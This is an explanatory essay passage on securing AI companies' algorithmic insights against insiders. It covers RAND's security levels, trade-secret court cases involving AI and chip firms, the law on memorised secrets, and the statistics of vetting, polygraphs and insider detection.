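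Nearly all of these measures apply to current employees. At ISL5, an employee who moves from one top compartment to another may face a cooling-off period, while one who leaves for a rival faces the exit procedure and a non-disclosure agreement. The benchmarks don't include non-competes, which bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time, or garden leave, a paid period during which the employee may neither work nor join a rival. This gap is strange because the framework's experts considered former employees a feasible route even for amateurs.

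### Dr. Chen's request

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

With no compartments, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its systems, but any employee can still open the other team's files, so she reads the whole recipe.

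At ISL2 she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and that leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. At ISL3 the two teams have codenames, ALPINE and SUMMIT. A member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

At ISL4, two authorised people must approve the transfer. Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and software tags any document she writes that draws on it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can't see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable disk under a two-person rule.

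For secrets in memory, the most important step in this example is from ISL1 to ISL2, which reduces what Dr. Chen knows from the full recipe to roughly what she needs for her work. She learns only slightly less at ISL5 than at ISL2. The later steps make it harder to steal ALPINE's files through her team's computers and easier to trace a copied document, but a hidden mark can't identify her if she describes the summary over dinner. The ALPINE researchers know the whole recipe at every level, and the main additional protections against what they might say are rules on their travel, relationships and conversations.

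The example also makes compartments look easier than they are, because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask and a summary answers her question. If she had a follow-up question, she would have to repeat the process. An exchange that might take a minute on Slack could take days at ISL5.

### What the experts agreed and disagreed about

The experts agreed strongly that insights need more sophisticated compartments than weights do, and that insiders and human intelligence operations are among the main risks. They also broadly agreed on the contents of ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly ordinary good practice.

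Participants disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. States do bug rooms. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which US intelligence did not discover until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

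These cases show that the attack is feasible, but they don't show that a soundproof room is the best use of an AI company's money. Soundproofing is much more useful to a company that also controls where its staff talk, because an adversary can listen in restaurants instead if researchers discuss the same work there. ISL4 confines discussions of extremely sensitive insights to soundproof rooms, and ISL5 limits all discussion of insights to approved secure places.

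According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts also disagreed about whether strong security was worth the lost productivity in a particular organisation. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security reduced productivity. Whether it is worth it depends on the value of the insights, which RAND deliberately did not try to estimate.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

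The panel was much better qualified to judge attacks than to judge how the defences would affect research. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human intelligence attacks, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. Some had more than one area of expertise, so these counts may understate how many knew about AI. Even so, few are likely to have run a research team, and how compartments affect research teams is a large part of what a company would need to know before adopting ISL4.

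Readers cannot check the scores, which appear neither in the report nor on its web page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the full results are in an appendix, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation and contains the Dr. Chen example. The 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues did include a capability assessment, and its acknowledgements name many of its experts, including the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. The 2026 participants are anonymous, which may have made them more candid but prevents outsiders from judging their experience.

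The meaning of the scores is also unclear. One chapter describes yes-or-no ratings that RAND converted to a five-point scale, while another says the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. The two methods would measure different things. If all twenty experts thought an attack was barely feasible, yes-or-no answers would give it the highest possible score, though each expert might have given it a 2 on a five-point scale.

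Scores based on twenty yes-or-no answers are also imprecise. If ten experts said yes and RAND converted the share to a score proportionally, the score would be 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 3.9. This interval assumes the panel was a random sample of experts, which it was not. Small differences between routes would mean little even if RAND had published them. The unanimous or nearly unanimous findings, such as the importance of insiders, are a more reliable record of what specialists think.

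Nobody tested the defences. RAND used the gap scores to adjust the levels, so a good match between levels and attackers partly reflects how RAND built them. It reports no second round of ratings for the finished version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are making a judgement when they write that ISL4 can "likely" stop a standard state operation. They are open about this, and warn readers not to treat the levels as a standard or a compliance checklist. I trust the catalogue of routes more than the claim that a particular set of measures would stop a particular attacker.

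### Whether AI companies should lock down

RAND takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for much stricter secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of national defence projects. He thought they could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security.

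He argues that protecting algorithmic secrets is more urgent than protecting weights. Stealing the weights of GPT-4 would have mattered little because better models would soon replace it, so companies had some time to prepare for the theft of a truly dangerous model. But they were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind such a model, and a spy could take those immediately.

This is a good reason to protect insights early if they will still be valuable when the dangerous model arrives. Many won't be if the field's efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year. The argument is stronger for preventing a continuing leak than a single theft, because a spy who reports every month passes on each new method before it becomes outdated.

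In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) replied that Aschenbrenner's prediction of imminent artificial general intelligence rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. This objection concerns timing rather than secrecy. If artificial general intelligence is further off, today's secrets are more likely to be obsolete by the time it arrives, but companies also have longer to build secure facilities.

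Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, applied separate security levels to weights and algorithmic secrets more than a year before RAND published its own. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the US field. OpenBrain reaches level 5 for both weights and secrets by December 2027, with AI systems doing much of the security work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the buildings, accreditation and supply of cleared staff for ISL5 to take years, and AI labour seems unlikely to speed up background investigations as much as it speeds up programming. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of a task force of about 40 people said it aimed to make level 5 an option for US labs within three years.

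One argument against lockdown is that secrecy about algorithms doesn't work for long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading US models on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They present this as evidence that insights can make up for a shortage of chips. But they attribute the success at least partly to DeepSeek's own algorithmic innovations, which tighter security at American laboratories would not have prevented. The budget comparison may also mislead, because the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covers only the final training run, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Rivals' own discoveries limit what secrecy can achieve, but delaying rivals by several months may still be worthwhile.

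*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that security strong enough to resist states would greatly slow both safety research and work on making models more capable. A company that adopted it alone might lose its lead to one that didn't, and safety researchers would find it harder to learn what other teams had discovered. A separate RAND study of how governments could regulate AI security, which drew on seven compliance regimes in US industries, warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm US competitiveness. Neither work estimates the size of the slowdown at ISL4 or ISL5.

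In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan goes further and suggests that better security could make things worse. He reasons that if anyone could easily steal any trained model, training one would bring no commercial or military advantage, so few would invest in it. This thought experiment describes an extreme case in which whole models are stolen, and it applies less well to insights, because a company with more chips can profit from an idea that everyone knows. Investment in language models grew enormously after Google published the transformer in 2017.

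The case for secrecy is strongest for certain kinds of insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying special attention to methods applied after a model's initial training, because these are often cheap enough for a small team to use on a public model. If one of them made it much easier for non-experts to build a weapon, delaying its spread by even a year could be valuable. If a method only makes training cheaper, secrecy mainly benefits the company that owns it, and whether society gains or loses from a leak is, they write, "highly contested".

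## Court cases: what employees have taken from AI and chip companies

RAND's panel thought even an amateur could get secrets out of a former employee. Court cases are the best public evidence of what employees have taken, but much of that evidence consists of one side's accusations in indictments and civil complaints. Of the recent American cases described here, only the prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding has reached a verdict.

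### Files

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

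According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which made the copying harder to detect. Google questioned him in early December 2023 about a later upload, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. Google found the main theft only at the end of that month, when it searched its network records after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that prosecutors also alleged he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office.

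In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He held that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government, or knew that he would, when he copied the files. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China's computing infrastructure catch up, but only in late 2023, months after the main uploads. The trade-secret convictions stand, so Ding remains convicted of stealing for his own business rather than for a foreign state.

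The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to twelve months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Each count of theft carried a maximum of ten years. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

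Google could have stopped these uploads by blocking transfers from work machines to personal cloud accounts. Failing that, it could have compared its door records with signs that Ding was abroad, such as his login locations. RAND recommends combining records like this only at ISL4, but here it would have helped against a single employee who had lent someone his badge.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025 in another case about files. It alleges that he copied trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, then resigned three days later to join OpenAI, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* adds that xAI accuses him of taking the entire source code of its chatbot, Grok, despite access limits and monitoring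 for unusual downloads. According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying when it reviewed its security logs after he resigned. Li denies wrongdoing, and the suit was still active in June 2026.

In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its secrets, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. An order like this works well for files, because an examiner can check whether someone has deleted them, but nobody could confirm that Li had forgotten what he knew. If the allegations are true, a block on uploads would have prevented the copying.

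Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, is about consumer devices rather than AI models, but it has the widest range of alleged methods. Apple accuses Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026, of keeping his work laptop and using a flaw in Apple's login system to download dozens of confidential files while working for his new employer. Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported that the evidence includes messages on a former colleague's Apple laptop in which Liu allegedly called his continued access "so funny". Two of the cheapest controls available would have stopped him: refusing to complete an employee's exit until the laptop is returned, and testing whether closed accounts still work.

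OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. It claims that an employee who went back to Apple after six months sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for these claims.

### Photographs, handwriting and recordings

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of the chip maker TSMC over its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One had moved to a company that supplies TSMC with equipment. Prosecutors accused him of asking the other two, who then still worked at TSMC, for confidential information and photographing what they showed him. TSMC said it had noticed unusual activity during routine monitoring. Its logs would not have shown the photographs, but opening a document to photograph it leaves a record.

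A phone ban would probably have stopped this only if it also applied wherever staff could log in, because an engineer who can open the document at home can photograph it there.

In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of memory-chip technology from Samsung to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They said one former Samsung researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Copying by hand produces no file, photograph or print job that software could detect.

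A rough calculation suggests why someone might risk carrying notes instead of memorising the steps. If each of 500 steps takes 50 characters to describe, the full set runs to 25,000 characters, or about a dozen pages. At Landauer's estimate of 2 bits a second, learning them would take about three and a half hours if they were as predictable as ordinary English, and more than 16 if they were random. Process steps are full of temperatures, times and gas flows, so they are probably closer to random. A small error in one of them might also ruin the chip, so written notes are much more useful than memory.

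Physical searches are the appropriate control for handwritten notes. RAND recommends searching people who leave secure areas at ISL4, and a company could also forbid private notebooks there or issue numbered ones. An employee could still memorise five steps a day and write them down at home, finishing in 100 working days.

Secrets can also be taken by recording conversations. In October 2026 a court ordered a former OpenAI engineer to stay in custody after prosecutors accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Companies can reduce this risk by searching meeting rooms for devices and limiting who can enter the rooms.

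### Memory

None of the accusations described so far depends on what an employee remembered. Memory matters more in xAI's separate suit against OpenAI and in the parts of Apple's suit that concern job interviews.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer. It accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying files, and claimed that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI did. xAI then amended its complaint to focus on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and wanted the techniques that Li understood.

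Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), she found that asking candidates about their previous work is routine, and that treating it as theft could make employers liable whenever they asked. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reported that she also said xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any of its secrets in the presentation. The ruling means that xAI could not describe a disclosure specifically enough to continue, which is hard for a company that did not attend the presentation. It leaves open whether Li disclosed any secrets.

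xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the restraining order led OpenAI to withdraw his offer, he never started work there, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge on the job.

Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, the former Apple vice president Tang Tan, asked candidates to bring physical parts to interviews for "show and tell" sessions. Apple also alleges that he used its internal project names and technical terms when he questioned them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?* He could use those names from memory, without a file. They would help an interviewer elicit secrets in conversation, because a candidate is likely to speak more freely to someone who already seems to know about the project.

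Apple also says that Liu advised an Apple engineer to study confidential material before her interviews at OpenAI, and gave tips on copying files without alerting Apple's security team, according to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit?* (2026). Apple can make the accusation because it has evidence of the advice. If the engineer had read the documents and talked about them without being advised to, Apple would have had only a record of an employee opening files she was allowed to open.

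Controls on files would not have prevented this. A stricter need-to-know rule could have kept some of the material from her, but not what she needed for her job. The hiring company is better placed to prevent it, by telling interviewers not to ask about unreleased work and candidates not to volunteer it. OpenAI said in August that Tan had told employees not to use other companies' confidential information.

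Apple's suit has already gone further than xAI's. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* described the agreement as voluntary, although Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop. The judge can enforce the agreement either way. It also requires OpenAI to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027. Neither company has proved its allegations of theft, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026).

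### Whether a memorised secret is still a secret in law

A company that sues under the main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, must show that the information had economic value because it was not publicly known, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. The company does not have to show that anyone took a document.

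The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled on memorised trade secrets in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008). Robert Martin worked for a firm that designed and administered pension plans, and left to run a competing business. He took no documents, but he remembered who the firm's clients were and persuaded fifteen of them to move to him. He argued that a client list in his head could not be a trade secret. The court held that a trade secret remains one when somebody memorises it. Otherwise employees could lawfully take any trade secret they could remember.

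Courts also protect an employee's right to use general skill and knowledge, even if she acquired it at her employer's expense. An engineer who learned to run large training jobs at one company may run them at another. The same federal statute requires a judge who restricts someone's new job to have evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely of what the person knows. California courts go further. They hold that possessing a trade secret without using or disclosing it is not misappropriation, and they reject the argument, which some other states accept, that a person in a similar new job will inevitably disclose what she knows.

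The two rules are easy to apply to a list of fifteen clients, because such a list is clearly not a skill. They are much harder to apply to a method of training AI models. Suppose an engineer's company runs forty experiments on how much computer code to include in a model's training text, and finds that 20% works best, but only in the last tenth of training. She then moves to a rival, which asks her to plan its next model.

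If she writes "20% code, in the last tenth", she has probably disclosed a secret. Suppose she instead proposes a small experiment on when to introduce code. Any competent engineer might suggest that, and she would have done so before she joined the old company. But because she knows where to look, she tests three settings instead of forty, and one of them is right. Her notes will look like those of a skilled researcher who got lucky. She may even think she was using her judgement, and to some extent she was, since those forty experiments helped form it.

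She could also help her new employer just by telling a colleague who proposes adding the code at the start that it probably isn't worth trying. Knowing that something fails may be valuable enough to count as a trade secret, but a court could hardly require her to let a colleague waste a month on an idea she expects to fail.

Her old employer would have to say exactly what she took. If it claims "the 20% setting in the last tenth of training", the secret is definite, but she can avoid using it by choosing 18%. If it claims "knowledge of how to schedule training data", the claim covers everything useful she learned and most of what anyone in her profession knows. Tacit knowledge is even harder to claim because the company cannot write it down fully.

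### How a company could prove that a rival used a secret

An employer that can't observe a disclosure may still be able to infer it from what a rival does next. Beck Reed Riden describe a case in which WeRide, a maker of self-driving cars, accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its source code and starting a rival, AllRide. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof that WeRide's code required. The court found this sufficient for a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending.

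This kind of reasoning doesn't depend on how the knowledge left the company, so in principle it would also work for knowledge carried in memory. In another case, a software company pointed out that a rival's product contained the same peculiar bugs as its own. That evidence works only for copied code, because nobody would reproduce a program's bugs from memory.

Language models offer fewer clues of either kind. Rivals release better models every few months without stealing anything, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. Even a model's developers can't usually tell from its weights which idea made it better. The most useful evidence would be the rival's internal records of who suggested what, but a plaintiff normally gets those only if its case survives the first attempt to have it dismissed, and xAI's case did not. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*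 (Schliep, 2026) reports that, the day before the October hearing, Apple won faster access to some of OpenAI's documents.

### Why so few cases involve memory

These cases are a poor guide to how secrets usually leak, because employers and prosecutors need evidence to bring a case. Suppose 100 employees steal files and another 100 pass on secrets from memory, and employers catch 20 of the first group and one of the second. Court records would then contain twenty times as many file thefts as leaks from memory, though both were equally common. These detection rates are invented, but the real ones almost certainly differ by a large amount.

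The court cases about stolen files have the same bias. Ding promoted his company in public, and Liu allegedly joked about his access in writing. Careful thieves are less likely to end up in court, so controls that would have stopped the people in these cases might not stop thieves who haven't been caught.

The cases also don't show what share of employees take secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and the October agreement covers the devices of 14 employees. Even if all 14 came from Apple and had taken something, they would be about 3.5% of the former Apple employees there. The true share could be lower, because nobody has proved anything against the 14, or much higher, because copying a device doesn't capture what its owner remembers.

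Companies and prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. A company may not sue if a trial would embarrass it or force it to describe the secret. American prosecutors have prioritized theft that benefits China, so the nationalities of the people they charge are weak evidence of who leaks most often.

The record contains the least evidence on how much harm the leaks did. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, but it did not decide whether his start-up had the chips and staff to build anything with them.

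A leak from memory is most likely to reach court when its results are visible from outside. Martin took no documents, but his old employer could see that fifteen clients had left and where they had gone. A company whose training method leaked through an employee's memory would see only that a competitor's next model was somewhat better or cheaper.

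## Detecting insiders: records of vetting and monitoring

Employers usually see the results of a leak too late to prevent the harm. Governments have therefore long tried to identify disloyal staff earlier, by vetting people before giving them access to secrets and monitoring them afterwards. One tool is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. An examiner then judges from the recording whether the person is lying.

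### Why a good test accuses so many loyal people

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. If examiners make the polygraph test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees (16%) also fail it. Only one in 201 people who fail is a spy because loyal employees far outnumber spies, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

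Examiners can reduce false alarms by failing people only on stronger evidence. In the same example, 39 loyal employees fail under this stricter standard of evidence, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The test then classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

An AI laboratory with 3,000 staff and 2 insiders who leak secrets would do even worse, because insiders are rarer there. With the same error rates, the results would on average be:

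| Workforce and test | Insiders caught | Insiders missed | Loyal people who fail | Share of failures who are insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 staff, sensitive test | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| 10,000 staff, strict test | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 21 |
| 3,000 staff, sensitive test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 480 | 1 in 301 |
| 3,000 staff, strict test | 0.4 | 1.6 | 12 | 1 in 30 |

If the two insiders' results are independent, the strict test has a 64% chance of missing both.

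The arithmetic is simpler with odds. Before the sensitive test, the odds that a given employee is an insider are 2 to 2,998, or about 1 to 1,500. An insider is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80% against 16%), so failing multiplies the odds by five, to about 1 to 300. The same calculation works for any warning sign, including debts, foreign travel and alerts from monitoring software. A sign that is only slightly more common among insiders than among loyal employees hardly changes the odds.

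These figures overstate how well the polygraph works, because the National Research Council assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. All 57 studies behind its accuracy estimates tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four of them imitated security screening. Someone who has just taken part in a mock theft knows whether she is lying about it. In screening, examiners ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, and a researcher who has discussed her field at a dozen conferences may not know the true answer. The question does at least cover spoken disclosures, which file logs don't record.

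Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the National Research Council advised agencies that use it to treat a failure only as a reason for a detailed investigation. If investigations confirmed 90% of insiders and cleared 99% of loyal people, about 5 of the 480 loyal staff who failed at the laboratory would remain under suspicion, alongside 1.4 insiders on average. That is a much better ratio, but if each investigation took a week, the laboratory would need about ten investigators working full time for a year.

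Testing makes more sense after a known leak. If one of twenty people must have leaked a document, the sensitive test would on average fail three innocent people, and it would catch the leaker 80% of the time. But truthful people whom others believe guilty may show the same bodily responses as liars.

Before the review came out, Congress had told the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to take the review's findings into account in a new polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still set out options ranging from expanding the programme to ending polygraph screening.

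### Spies who had passed vetting

The US defence department founded a research centre on personnel security, PERSEREC, in 1986, after learning that the Navy radioman John Walker had been betraying secrets for about 20 years. The centre's fourth study of espionage, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), uses public information to cover 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. When their offences began, 138 of them, about two-thirds, held a security clearance and had therefore passed some form of vetting. Another 62 held no clearance, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

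Most known spies had a clearance, so holding one is weak evidence that a particular suspect is innocent. The two-thirds figure is not the failure rate of vetting, because the study leaves out applicants whom investigators turned away and cleared employees who never spied.

Of the 207 people whose route into espionage is known, 120 volunteered, 57 were recruited by foreign intelligence services, and 30 were recruited by friends or relatives. Training staff to recognise an approach by a foreign agent is worthwhile, but it would have been irrelevant to most of these cases. The figures include people without clearances, so the share of volunteers among vetted employees may differ.

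Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 people. Another 52 acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, and 27 out of resentment, usually about their treatment at work. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Money became less dominant over time. Among the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, it was the main motive for 25, and loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 24. Herbig had to judge most of these motives from published accounts, and spies who are caught often describe their motives in a flattering way.

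Background checks look for some of these motives, but checks done only at hiring would miss the many that develop later. Half of the people who began in 1990 or later were at least 40 at the time. About a third of all 209 reportedly had trouble with debt in the months before they began, and 19 had recently separated from a partner.

Checking again later wouldn't show who is an insider, because many loyal people also have debts. Suppose that 10% of the laboratory's loyal staff have debts, compared with a third of insiders. Investigating everyone with debts would turn up 300 loyal people and an average of about 0.7 insiders. Herbig reports no comparison group of loyal employees, so the true ratio is unknown.

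Employers also ask staff to report things about themselves, which works badly with people who have something to hide. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a top-level clearance, began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name.

Authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 spies before they passed anything on, but 117 spied for at least a year and 56 for five years or more. The share who lasted five years fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began in 1990 or later. The data may exaggerate this fall, which Herbig calls heartening. Someone who began in 2012, for example, could not have reached five years before the study's period ended in 2015, and the most successful recent spies may be missing from the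 data because nobody has caught them.

Published accounts of the cases mention 258 instances of a method that led to detection, including 83 of surveillance and 71 of tips. Surveillance usually begins after somebody is under suspicion, so these numbers may understate the importance of tips. However, authorities often conceal how they caught a spy, so this is one of the less reliable parts of the study.

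The polygraph's record in individual cases is mixed. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine test in October 1995. The failure prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, a use of the test that the National Research Council later recommended, and the FBI arrested him a year later. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who made more than a million dollars from spying, passed his polygraph tests. Cuban intelligence had Ana Montes and the woman who recruited her practise for the test before they began their government careers.

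### Spies who relied on memory

Memory accounts for 30 of the 270 mentions of how spies carried or recorded what they passed on. Its share rose from 5% in the earliest group to 14% in the most recent. As with trade-secret cases, the true share is probably higher because memory leaves little evidence.

Kendall Myers, a US State Department analyst, spied for Cuba with his wife Gwendolyn for about 30 years. He memorised information at work or took notes, and she wrote it up at home. He occasionally took documents home and returned them the next morning. The FBI began looking for a spy in the department only in 2006. It arrested the couple in 2009, after Myers told an undercover agent posing as a Cuban that returning to espionage might be fun.

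Undercover agents also caught Robert Hoffman, who had worked with submarine sensors in the US Navy. He drew attention by visiting Belarus and boasting on social media that he had met its president. After he retired, the FBI sent him a letter that appeared to come from a Russian, and within hours he agreed to help. According to the prosecutor, he wrote his own documents from memory instead of handing over official ones. The FBI didn't need to detect copied files to find him, but an AI company could hardly test its former staff by posing as a rival and offering them money.

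Someone in prison can still sell what he remembers. About ten years after his arrest, Nicholson used his son Nathan to sell the Russians details of his last months as their agent, including how he thought the CIA had caught him. He wanted to be paid before the information became outdated. The Russians paid $47,000. The FBI had been monitoring father and son, and it arrested Nathan in 2009.

### Warning signs that organisations ignored

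Colleagues often notice warning signs that vetting has missed. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies to warn nuclear managers against common mistakes. It cites a study of employees who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried a supervisor or colleague with their behaviour, which their organisations ignored. The figure leaves out harmless employees who also worried their colleagues, so it can't show how useful a report would be.

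The most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. For years he had openly defended suicide bombers, and the FBI had seen his emails to a foreign extremist. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, the Army was short of officers, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base, so his superiors gave him good reviews. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements would look discriminatory. Two FBI-led offices each thought the other was monitoring his messages. When one finally looked into him, its staff read the misleading reviews and didn't speak to anyone who worked with him.

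The compartments that protect secrets also restrict who learns about a troubling employee, which can make such failures more likely. A company that separates its research teams should therefore let a small security group see personnel reports from all of them.

Bunn and Sagan also warn managers against relying on background checks. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear plant when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. One manager later stood trial as an accomplice and was acquitted. If the official account is right, no check on the managers' honesty could have prevented the robbery.

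One bank required two managers to open its vault, but robbers coerced both. About 10% of the insider crimes in a database of guarded sites involved more than one insider, so a two-person rule reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in a database of guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Insiders can also study the controls. Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff switched off a sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building triggered it, so every employee knew which day would be best for a theft.

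At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, which made people careless. When an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke through four fences there in 2012, nobody checked the alarms until the three had been hammering on the wall of a uranium store for some time. Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because security failed, so they provide good evidence of what can go wrong but little evidence of how often it does.

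### Watching people who are about to leave

An employer can reduce the base-rate problem by concentrating on a group in which theft is more common, such as people who have resigned. The CERT programme, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, collects cases of American insider crime from court records and news reports. By 2011 its database had more than 550 cases, over 80 of them thefts of intellectual property (Software Engineering Institute, 2011).

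In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) examined 48 thefts of intellectual property by departing insiders and reported that more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. They preliminarily estimated that employers could catch about 70% of thieves by reviewing only the last two months of employment.

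Reviewing two months of activity for each departing employee would take far less work than watching everybody all year. If 300 of a laboratory's 3,000 staff leave each year, the reviews would cover 600 person-months instead of 36,000. The laboratory would have to keep its logs for at least two months, because some people resign and leave on the same day. The personnel department would have to tell the IT staff promptly about each resignation, and someone who knows the material would have to judge whether a transfer looked suspicious.

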